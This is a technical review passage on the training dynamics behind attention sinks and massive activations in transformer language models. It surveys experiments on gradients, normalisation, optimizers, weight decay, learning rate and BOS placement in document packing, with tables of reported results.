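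The sink's key also receives gradients from later positions, each weighted by $a_{ts}\,\langle g_t,\, v_s - y_t\rangle$, where $y_t$ is the head's output. When a head gives nearly all its attention to the sink, $y_t$ is close to $v_s$, so this weight becomes small. The first token's query receives no gradient because the token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect. Chen and colleagues measured the same pattern in their own models and in released ones. Value gradients spiked most at the first token, key gradients spiked less, and query gradients were comparatively flat.

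### How common gradient sinks are

Chen and colleagues measure a gradient sink by dividing the first token's gradient at the attention layer's normalised input by the average gradient over positions 1 to 31 (counting from zero). The median of this ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100. They found this in models of 0.1 and 1 billion parameters they trained themselves, and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. For these four released models, they computed the gradients on 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens after training had finished, so the ratios may differ from those in the original training run.

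The ratios are far below the 2,000 to 1 that the example might suggest, probably in part because a layer also has heads without sinks, later gradients partly cancel out, and more positions can attend to early tokens than to the average token.

### How a large norm damps the gradient

On its way from the attention layer back to the residual stream, the gradient has to pass through RMSNorm. For a vector $x$, RMSNorm multiplies the gradient's length by at most

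$$\frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the vector's root mean square. A single activation of 2,622 among 4,096 coordinates raises $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ to at least 41. With a gain of 1, no more than 1/41 of the gradient's length gets through.

To see whether this happens in practice, Chen and colleagues compared gradients at several points around the attention layer. At the first token, the gradient grew enormously inside the layer. RMSNorm then shrank it, more strongly where activations were larger. In most layers, the total gradient in the residual stream, including the part that bypasses the layer, ended up almost the same length as before. Massive activations thus occur where they are needed to keep the large gradient from spreading.

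These measurements show that a large norm has this effect, but not that the effect is why training produces the norm. Gradient descent reduces the loss and doesn't directly minimize gradient size. RMSNorm may provide a link. Because rescaling $x$ doesn't change RMSNorm's output, the gradient it passes back is almost perpendicular to $x$, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer. Strong gradients would therefore lengthen $x$ until its larger norm made them weak. This is only a conjecture, because training updates weights rather than activations, and the weights that produce $x$ also process other tokens.

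### Weakening the gradients during training

If gradient pressure causes massive activations, reducing it should shrink them even while the sink remains. To test this, Chen and colleagues designed V-scale, which rescales each value vector before the head averages them:

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\, v$$

The constant $C$ starts near the squared length of a typical value vector, and each head then learns its own $C$. V-scale leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so it doesn't directly change the attention weights.

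V-scale mainly affects sink tokens because their values are short. If a value has a tenth of the typical length, V-scale reduces its gradient to about 1% in directions perpendicular to the value and 3% along it. It leaves the gradients of much longer values almost unchanged.

In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median gradient-sink ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sink rate stayed high and rose slightly in several layers, but the first token's norm in the residual stream clearly fell, as did the norm of the feed-forward networks' output there. The sink rate and norms followed the same pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters.

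V-scale also makes the sink's value shorter in the forward pass, which could itself explain the result. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a backward-only control at 0.3 billion parameters. It uses the original values in the forward pass but computes gradients as if V-scale had been applied:

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{BO}} = \mathrm{sg}(v) + \phi v - \mathrm{sg}(\phi v), \qquad \phi = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}$$

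The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps a quantity's value but blocks its gradient. The last two terms therefore cancel in the forward pass, leaving $v$, while only the middle term contributes to the gradient in the backward pass. This control suppressed massive activations about as much as full V-scale did, but substantial sinks remained.

The control is the best evidence that sinks cause massive activations through their effect on gradients, but it is less conclusive about why the gradients matter. The early feed-forward network that produces the massive activation learns partly from gradients through the sink's value. Weakening those gradients could simply reduce how strongly training pushes the network toward a large output, whether or not that output acts as a damper. The control also weakens the gradients of other tokens, roughly halving them in most directions when a value has its typical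 starting length. Training a model with all value gradients reduced equally would show how much of the effect is specific to the sink.

### What happens to the model without them

At 1 billion parameters, full V-scale barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text (22.83, compared with 22.84 for the standard model). Average accuracy on ten standard tasks was 52.2% with full V-scale and 51.6% for the standard model. On a test that hides several facts in a text of 2,048 tokens and asks for one of them, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 71.6%. A harder test with a single hidden fact gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues averaged the retrieval scores over five random seeds, but the seeds varied only the test, not the training run, so some of the gain could be luck.

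Chen and colleagues also tested how much V-scale narrows the range of activations by storing both models' activations as 8-bit integers, with one fixed scale for all tokens. On that scale, one huge value leaves too few steps to tell the small ones apart. Perplexity rose to 33.55 in the standard model but only to 25.46 with V-scale. Accuracy at finding one of several facts fell to 2.8% in the standard model and to 56.0% with V-scale. Neither model lost much when the scale could adapt to each token, which confirms that the damage comes from the range. Compressing only the inputs to the last matrix of each feed-forward network had nearly the same effect as compressing all layers. V-scale also reduced activations most in the feed-forward outputs.

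### The older explanation

Sun and colleagues had proposed the opposite order, in which massive activations come first and cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that carry them. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on these tokens from layer 3 on, immediately after the massive activations appear. Sun and colleagues suspected that normalisation makes such a token's key distinctive. The token's value vector is nearly fixed, so each head adds much the same vector at every later position.

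*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes in more detail the feed-forward step by which Llama-2-7B marks its first token. The network multiplies two projections of the token's vector. For a few output coordinates, both projections respond to almost the same direction, so the output grows with the square of the vector's alignment with that direction. After this step, the vectors of all tokens with massive activations, including delimiters, point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1).

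*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also starts from the forward pass and traces massive activations to the RMSNorm and feed-forward weights of a single layer. Making this layer's output vector less rigid weakens attention sinks, even without further training. Changing the state of a token with massive activations can therefore change its sink in a trained model, which supports the older explanation. But this does not show that the activations had to be massive for the sink to form.

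### Designs that separate sinks from massive activations

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests whether massive activations and attention sinks can occur without each other. It reports results from Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different design or training setting.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
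| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Extra output norm, with input norm only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Output gate for each coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Loss counted only at positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |

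The three normalisation changes cut the largest activation by 86% to 98% but leave many sinks. Massive activations therefore aren't necessary for sinks, which rules out the strictest version of the older explanation. The extra output norm limits how much any block can add to the residual stream, yet the model trains slightly better than the standard model. Models of this design evidently don't need massive activations to keep training stable.

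DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately with an S-shaped function that is almost flat for large inputs, so it blocks their gradients without activations in the thousands. This result also fits the gradient account, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile with that account. Few heads are sink heads, so little gradient should accumulate, yet the largest activation is about ten times the standard value in one model and twice the standard value in the other. Massive activations may have some other cause in these models. Or the sink rate, which follows Gu and colleagues' measure, could be misleading. If it uses their usual length of 64 tokens, it would cover only positions where these models never had to predict anything, and would miss sinks that later positions use. Measuring attention and gradients at positions beyond 2,048 would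 show which explanation is right.

Output gates reduce attention sinks and massive activations together. In Kim and colleagues' Pythia-style models, the gate that removed the first-token sink also cut the first token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average of the other tokens. Their measure of massive activations fell from 320.0 to 67.4. These changes are consistent with sinks causing large gradients, which then cause massive activations. But the gate affects both the forward and backward passes, so the comparison can't show which change came first.

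### Sinks on a key bias

Gu and colleagues' models with a key bias have strong sinks but no massive activations. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, the massive activations disappeared and the model performed as well as before.

Both explanations predict this. A learned key is distinctive from the start, so no token needs a massive activation to attract attention. The gradients also go directly to the bias parameters rather than through a token's residual stream, so they don't accumulate there and RMSNorm has nothing to damp. These models are good evidence that sinks don't require massive activations, but they don't help to choose between the two explanations.

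A third GPT-2 model in the same experiment had a learned token before every text instead of an extra key and value, and it kept its massive activations. This token has its own embedding, so heads could in principle recognise it without an outlier. But it still passes through the residual stream and receives gradients from every later position. The result fits the gradient account slightly better, though the model might also need the large norm to keep the token's direction stable across layers.

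### How they grow over a training run

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracks massive activations across Pythia checkpoints for several model sizes. The growth of these activations fits an exponentially modulated logarithm, a curve with five parameters. The paper also presents a machine-learning method to predict those parameters. A logarithm rises quickly and then ever more slowly, but multiplying it by a decaying exponential can make it peak and decline. Massive activations can therefore follow this kind of curve without growing until the end of training.

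Massive activations don't always end up larger after longer training, either. When *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* doubled the training data of its standard model to 200 billion tokens, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Stronger sinks therefore don't necessarily mean larger activations, whose size also depends on settings such as weight decay and the AdamW optimizer.

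The fitted curve describes when massive activations grow, but not why. Both explanations allow a fast rise followed by a plateau, but they differ in what should come first. If massive activations create sinks, they should appear before or together with the sinks. If gradients from sinks create massive activations, attention to the first token should rise first. Kim and colleagues saw attention and value gradients grow in the same middle-to-late layers during training, as the gradient account predicts, but this doesn't establish whether attention rose before massive activations appeared.

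The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of training. Early on, a modest outlier could give the first token a recognisable direction, and heads could begin to use it as a sink. Their attention would then route more gradients back to the token, and its activations would grow far larger than heads need to recognise it. In the finished model, the massive activation would appear in an earlier layer than the sink, even though most of its growth would have happened after the sink formed.

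## How do the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay change the outcome?

Within the usual range, raising either the learning rate or weight decay produces more sink heads, but more weight decay also makes massive activations smaller. Replacing Adam, the usual optimizer, can remove most large activations, but in the most direct test of a replacement, most of the attention sink remained.

### How optimizers scale an update

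Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate $\eta$, so a weight with a gradient a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$, and uses their ratio. AdamW, the version used for most language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

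$\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A gradient that stays at 0.0001 moves a weight about as far as one that stays at 1, because $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both scale with the gradient. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes the update rule of Muon, a newer optimizer, as matrix-structured. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update's singular values, so that no direction gets a much larger step than the others. Adam rescales each weight separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written. This may be one reason a few coordinates of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest.

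### Learning rate

When Gu and colleagues lowered the learning rate of their small Llama-style model, sinks appeared later and fewer heads had them at the end of training. A lower rate also slows learning, so they trained some of the models with lower rates for more steps.

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44 | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.23 | 3.70 |
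| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11.21 | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81 | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2.90 | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29 | 3.67 |

In four of these runs, the learning rate times the number of steps is the same, ranging from 0.0008 for 10,000 steps to 0.0001 for 80,000. As the learning rate decreases across these runs, the sink rate falls from 23.44% to 6.29%, or from about 19 of the model's 80 heads to 5. Weight decay can't explain the drop, because AdamW multiplies it by the learning rate, so total decay is about the same in all four runs.

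Loss falls from 3.79 to 3.67 across the same four runs. The model with the lowest loss in the table has the second-lowest sink rate, so a well-trained model doesn't need many sink heads. However, at a million tokens per step, the longest run would have gone through the 5 billion training tokens about 16 times, compared with 4 times in the standard run.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues report the sink rate and largest activation for their 7-billion-parameter models. Their standard model uses a learning rate that peaks at 0.0003 and falls to 0.00003, a weight decay of 0.1 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95. The model in each other row differs from it in one setting.

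| Setting | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Peak learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 1,447 |
| Peak learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8 | 2,251 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 3,773 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2 | 2,723 |
| Learning rate held at 0.0003 | 10.7 | 56.8 | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
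| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0 | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 1,855 |

Here too, the sink rate rises with the learning rate, but only up to 0.0006. The last setting, $\beta_2$, controls the span over which AdamW averages past squared gradients, which is roughly 10 steps at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. Setting $\beta_2$ to 0.999 gave a worse model and fewer sink heads.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the sink rate is a robust proxy for "optimization health", because poor settings lower it. Most of their runs fit this, but the one with a constant learning rate, which they list among the favourable settings, has a worse perplexity and a higher sink rate than the standard model. The long runs of Gu and colleagues don't fit either, since they had low losses and few sink heads. In both studies, the sink rate follows the learning rate more closely than the model's quality,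 until the learning rate becomes high enough to harm training. Neither study explains why higher learning rates should favour sinks.

### Batch size

Changing only the batch size had little effect on the sink rate. Gu and colleagues tried batches of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 million tokens and measured sink rates of 16.45%, 17.19%, 18.18% and 16.19%. The highest and lowest rates differ by the equivalent of less than two heads out of 80, even though the loss fell from 3.92 to 3.68.

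With the number of steps fixed, the model trained with the largest batches processed eight times as many tokens as the one trained with the smallest. The number and size of the updates therefore seem to matter more for sinks than the amount of text in each update. When runs use different batch sizes, it may be better to compare their sink histories by updates than by tokens. These sink rates were measured at the end of training, though, so they don't directly show when the first sinks formed. Developers also often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which could change the sink rate indirectly.

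### Weight decay

Gu and colleagues also varied weight decay, from none at all to 50 times their standard value of 0.1.

| Weight decay | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20 | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 15.39 | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.23 | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08 | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71 | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13 | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | 5.24 |

Sinks form without weight decay. The first three rows are nearly identical because such small decay values have little effect in a run of this length. The learning rate starts at 0.0004 and falls along a cosine curve for 20,000 steps. If it ends near zero, a weight that receives no gradient keeps about $e^{-4\lambda}$ of its original size, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. That is 96% at a decay of 0.01, 67% at 0.1, 14% at 0.5 and practically nothing at 5.

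At a decay of 0.5, about 33 of the 80 heads are sink heads, compared with about 12 without decay, although the model is slightly worse. Sinks nearly vanish at the largest decay values, but the model also learns much less. A loss of 5.24 corresponds to a perplexity of about 189, compared with 41 without decay. The 0.01% sink rate is therefore poor evidence that strong decay prevents sinks in a working model.

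In the 7-billion-parameter models, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the sink rate from 33.8% to 46.0% and improved perplexity. Moderate decay therefore raises the sink rate whether it helps the model or slightly harms it. This is somewhat surprising, because decay pulls query and key weights toward zero, which should make large attention scores harder to reach. One possible but untested explanation is that decay also shrinks any part of the first token's value vector that the loss doesn't maintain, and a smaller value vector makes the token a better sink.

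### Replacing Adam

*From Attention to Activation* identifies adaptive optimizers such as Adam as the main cause of outlier activations. It measures outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed activations and can reach the thousands when one coordinate dominates a large vector. The following results are for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters trained with different optimizers.

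| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

RMSProp rescales steps by the squared gradients, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradients themselves. SGD almost eliminates the outliers, but the SGD models needed eight times as many training steps, and those trained without momentum still had much worse perplexity.

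All four models used softmax-1, which had already removed the sinks, so these runs can't show whether SGD removes them. The first token was the most attended in about 2% of query-head pairs under every optimizer.

The paper then introduces OrthoAdam, which is meant to keep Adam's speed without its outliers. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix $Q$, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back:

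$$\bar g = Qg, \qquad \text{step} = Q^\top\,\frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{\bar v}+\epsilon}$$

The rotation spreads a signal concentrated in one coordinate over all of them. For example, a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 coordinates can become about 16 in each. Adam then has no single coordinate to favour. The researchers tested OrthoAdam and softmax-1 separately and together in longer runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

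| Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | First token most attended (% of pairs) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 52.7 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 2.4 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 42.4 | 23.1 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 1.9 | 22.8 |

(The largest activations are averages over layers.)

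OrthoAdam alone removes most of the outliers at ordinary tokens, but leaves most of the sink and much of the first token's massive activation. Softmax-1 alone removes the sink and cuts the first token's largest activation by 84%, but does not reduce the outliers at other tokens. Both changes are needed to remove the sink and nearly all of the outliers.

The paper concludes that sinks and outliers are unrelated. That seems right for the outliers that occur at every token, but it is less convincing for the first token. Removing the sink shrank the activation there, as the gradient-sink account predicts, even though the optimizer was still Adam.

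The optimizer doesn't fully explain outliers either. In a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis at the first token or at the others. Softmax-1 alone roughly halved it at the first token, but only the combination reduced it at the other tokens. OrthoAdam's effect also depends on the normalisation layer. In the shorter GPT-2 runs with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis was 3.0 when all coordinates shared a single gain, compared with 380.9 when each had its own gain, as is usual.

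In the artificial Bigram-Backcopy task, Guo and colleagues found that switching from Adam to SGD removed the large residual-stream norm at the first token but not the attention sink. Changing the attention function from softmax to ReLU removed both. This again links Adam to the massive activation more than to the sink.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) studied coordinates that are unusually large across a whole text. Lowering the learning rate reduced these outliers, sometimes without slowing training. Raising Adam's $\epsilon$ also reduced them, because it limits how much Adam can enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. If $\sqrt{v}$ is $10^{-6}$, a steady gradient produces a step of 99% of the learning rate with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, but only 9% with $10^{-5}$. In a 7-billion-parameter model,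 the larger $\epsilon$ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10, but training became much slower.

The optimizer SOAP gave better results. Like OrthoAdam, it runs AdamW in rotated coordinates, but it derives the rotation from the gradients instead of choosing one at random. In a standard model with 125 million parameters, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.19 to 14.80. The AdamW model used the larger $\epsilon$, so it already had some protection against outliers.

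He and colleagues don't report what happened to attention sinks. Their kurtosis also isn't comparable with the values above, because they first take the root mean square of each coordinate over all tokens. A value of 1,000 at one token in 512 adds only about 44 to that average, so a massive activation affects their kurtosis much less. Their results therefore support a link between Adam and outliers in general, but they don't isolate the massive activation at the sink.

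In the largest test of a changed optimizer, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens without the usual outliers (*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*). According to Su and colleagues, Muon alone didn't suppress outliers enough, and only the full recipe eliminated them. That recipe also changes the normalisation and the embeddings, so the result can't be credited to the optimizer alone.

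Su and colleagues write that changes to the training recipe can eliminate both sinks and massive activations, but the result they describe for this model concerns outliers. Several designs keep strong sinks after losing their massive activations, so the absence of outliers doesn't show that the sink is gone.

### Why massive activations stop growing

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied what limits a massive activation's size. They trained a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. Nearly all the large coordinates at the sink token rose, peaked and declined.

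One experiment tested whether weight decay causes the decline by continuing training from a checkpoint near the peak with and without it. The continuations used the same text in the same order and inherited the same optimizer averages. Over the next 8,000 steps, the median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its schedule.

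Weight decay was the only difference, so this is strong causal evidence for that model, but it concerns the median activation, not the massive one. At a constant learning rate, the massive activation levelled off without declining, and its measurements were noisier.

The evidence on the massive activation itself comes from runs with a decay of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made its peak both earlier and lower:

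$$t_{\text{peak}} \approx a - b\ln\lambda, \qquad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Four times the decay therefore halves the peak. With no decay, the activation didn't peak within the run. The measured exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on how McClendon and colleagues estimated it. With only four values of decay, this is better treated as an approximate rule than as an exact law.

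### The balance condition

McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between growth and decay. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one coordinate of the residual stream, and let $u$ be their gradient after AdamW's rescaling. If we ignore terms in $\eta^2$, the squared length of $w$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt} \approx -2\eta\big(\langle w,u\rangle + \lambda\|w\|^2\big)$$

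The weights grow when the updates lengthen them faster than decay shrinks them. We can write the growth rate from the updates as

$$\tilde G = -\frac{\langle w,u\rangle}{\|w\|^2}$$

so $w$ grows while $\tilde G > \lambda$ and peaks when $\tilde G = \lambda$. Suppose that the activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$ and that the push toward growth, $\|w\|\tilde G$, changes with size as $c\,m^q$. Setting the push equal to the pull of decay gives

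$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

An exponent of −1/2 requires $q=-1$, which means the push halves each time the activation doubles. McClendon and colleagues chose this value of $q$ to match their measurements, so the theory doesn't predict the exponent independently. With a steady learning rate, $q=-1$ also implies that $\|w\|$ grows with the square root of training time before the peak, which they observed.

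The omitted term in $\eta^2$, which comes from the squared length of each step, could also explain these two patterns. If the steps pointed in random directions, that term alone would make $\|w\|$ grow with the square root of time and settle at a size proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Better evidence for a directed push comes from McClendon and colleagues, who measured $\tilde G$ and found that it balanced the decay at the peak.

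The balance doesn't explain why the massive activation declined after its peak. At a decay of 0.1, the activation fell from about 45 to 37 even though the weights that wrote to it grew from a length of 10.8 to 11.5, so weight decay evidently didn't reduce it by shrinking those weights. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

The activations in this experiment are also far from those of a large model. An activation of 45 is below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation, so McClendon and colleagues instead selected the largest coordinate at the sink. Many other coordinates in their model were nearly as large, whereas a fully trained Pythia model has a few that are far larger than the rest. The weight decay interventions still need to be repeated in such a model.

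### How AdamW keeps large coordinates from decaying

In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients are far too weak to maintain the large coordinates, because they would lengthen the relevant weights at a relative rate of about 0.0001, compared with a weight decay of 0.01. A small gradient that keeps pointing the same way has a small $v$, so AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$ turns it into a substantial step. After this rescaling, the growth rate exceeded the decay for the large coordinates and was close to zero for randomly chosen ones.

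This could help explain why SGD produces so few outliers, because SGD uses the raw gradient, so these coordinates would shrink under the same decay. The measurement is approximate, though, because McClendon and colleagues had only Pythia's finished checkpoints and had to reconstruct the rescaling from gradients on Wikipedia text.

### Which coordinates carry the sink

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. In three runs of Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates at the sink token were as follows.

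| Run | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No coordinate appears twice, so the use of coordinate 2533 to carry the first token's marker in Llama-2-7B probably results from that training run rather than from the architecture.

In the default run, the three coordinates that ended up largest in the sink token were already the top three at around step 4,000 of 143,000. The sink then concentrated on them for the rest of training. Their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, as other coordinates shrank at different times.

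These coordinates also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered attention to the first token by only 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. A test that removes only the largest activation can therefore greatly underestimate how much the sink depends on massive activations.

In the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the gradient reaching the sink token depended on the token's overall size, whichever large coordinate they removed. They also enlarged the token, either by doubling its largest coordinate or by scaling up 16 coordinates together, and both changes raised its root mean square by the same amount. Within 300 steps, training had removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. Training therefore seems to regulate the token's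 total size without treating its largest coordinate differently.

It remains unknown why some large coordinates survive and others collapse. In Pythia-410M, the top three survived, but the fourth later collapsed. AdamW's push toward growth doesn't explain the difference, because its strength overlapped between the coordinates that survived and those that collapsed.

### More sink heads, smaller activations

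Gu and colleagues found that moderate weight decay encourages attention sinks, while McClendon and colleagues found that it limits the massive activations that accompany them. These findings are compatible because the number of sink heads can rise while the size of the massive activations falls.

In the 7-billion-parameter models, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the sink rate from 33.8% to 46.0% and reduced the largest activation from 12,275 to 3,818. This comparison has only one model at each setting, but both changes are large and agree with the smaller experiments.

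The smaller activation needn't weaken the sink, because RMSNorm keeps only the direction of the first token's vector, and a few large coordinates dominate that direction at either size. But this doesn't explain why more heads become sink heads, so decay must also affect sinks in some other way.

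## How do training data and document packing decide where the sink forms?

The sink tends to form on a token that nearly every later position can attend to, that heads can easily distinguish, and that contributes little to predicting the text. In ordinary pretraining, this is the first token of the training sequence, or the BOS token if every sequence starts with one. Researchers have moved the sink by changing the opening tokens of each sequence or by limiting which tokens later positions can attend to. Most of the results fit this rule, but a test with two random opening tokens doesn't. The experiments also used small models, of roughly 60 to 340 million parameters, except for the comparison of training with and without BOS, which includes models with more than a billion.

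### How packing builds a training sequence

Documents vary in length, but models train on sequences of equal length. Developers therefore join documents end to end, usually with an end-of-text token (EOS) at each boundary, and cut the result at fixed intervals. For example, if document A has four tokens, B has six and C has three, and each training sequence holds eight, packing gives two sequences.

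| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | EOS | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Sequence 2 | B4 | B5 | B6 | EOS | C1 | C2 | C3 | EOS |

The second sequence starts in the middle of document B. At real training lengths of 2,048 tokens or more, a cut rarely falls on a document boundary, so most sequences start with an arbitrary token. Training therefore does little to tie the sink to a particular word.

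With ordinary causal masking, C1 can attend to B4, B5 and B6, although they come from an unrelated document, and every position in the sequence can attend to B4. Intra-document masking blocks attention across document boundaries, so C1 can attend only to itself. B4 and C1 are now both in the position of a first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* showed in Llama-2-7B that preventing a token from attending to any earlier token is enough to turn it into a sink. With intra-document masking and rotary encoding, C's tokens get the same vectors as they would if C were the whole text.

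Developers can put a BOS token before each document or only at the start of each training sequence, and some leave it out. If it appears only at the start of the sequence, strict intra-document masking would hide it from every document except the first.

### What happens when BOS is removed

Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, using sequences of 2,048 tokens and different combinations of masking and BOS placement. When BOS appeared only at the start of the sequence, they changed the mask so every token could still attend to it. They measured the sink rate on the first token and the loss on 100 validation texts, with and without BOS.

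| Masking | BOS in training | Test text opens with | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | EOS, used as a BOS | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| Causal | None | Ordinary text | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Causal | Start of each sequence | BOS | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Causal | Start of each sequence | Ordinary text | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Intra-document | None | Ordinary text | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | BOS | 83.33 | 2.67 |
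| Intra-document | Before each document | Ordinary text | 50.24 | 2.68 |
| Intra-document | Start of each sequence | BOS | 90.56 | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Start of each sequence | Ordinary text | 0.00 | 7.78 |

(The test texts were 512 to 2,048 tokens long, so these rates aren't comparable with those that Gu and colleagues measured on 64 tokens.)

When every training sequence began with BOS, about 91% of heads formed a sink on it. Removing BOS at test time eliminated the sink and, under causal masking, raised the loss to 7.56, a perplexity of about 1,900 instead of 15. No ordinary token had appeared in first position during training, so the model had no chance to learn to turn one into a sink.

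Removing BOS removes the sink but also gives the model a kind of input that was absent from its training, so the test can't isolate the damage caused by losing the sink. That loss probably accounts for much of the damage, because Llama-2-13B broke down in a similar way when Xiao and colleagues dropped its first tokens from memory. Gu and colleagues also report a large drop in performance when they removed the learned sink token or learned key from models trained with one. In those models, the first token did not take over as the sink.

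The model trained without BOS under causal masking used whatever token came first as its sink. Its sink rate was 65% whether the test text opened with EOS or with an ordinary word. EOS had appeared throughout its training data, but mostly in the middle of sequences, so it had no special role as an opening token.

Placing BOS before each document gave an intermediate result. Removing it lowered the sink rate from 83% to 50% but raised the loss by only 0.01. Packing probably explains why. Almost every training sequence opens with the tail of a document whose BOS is in the previous sequence, so the model regularly processes text with no BOS in context and learns to use an ordinary first token as a sink as well.

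The lowest sink rate on familiar input, 28%, came from intra-document masking without BOS. Barbero and colleagues describe the sink in models trained without BOS as "slightly weaker", which understates a drop from 91% to 65% or 28%. Intra-document masking limits each token to its own document, and this shorter context may partly explain the low rate, since models trained on shorter contexts develop weaker sinks. But the model trained with BOS before each document had equally short contexts, and its sink rate was 50% when tested without BOS. Training with BOS may lead more heads to rely on a sink, and some of those heads may then use an ordinary first token when BOS is absent. Nobody has tested this, and with one model per combination, some of the difference could be due to chance.

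### BOS in larger models

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* removed BOS from the input of released models whose tokenizers normally add it. The table also gives the sink rate without the first two layers, because BOS matters most there.

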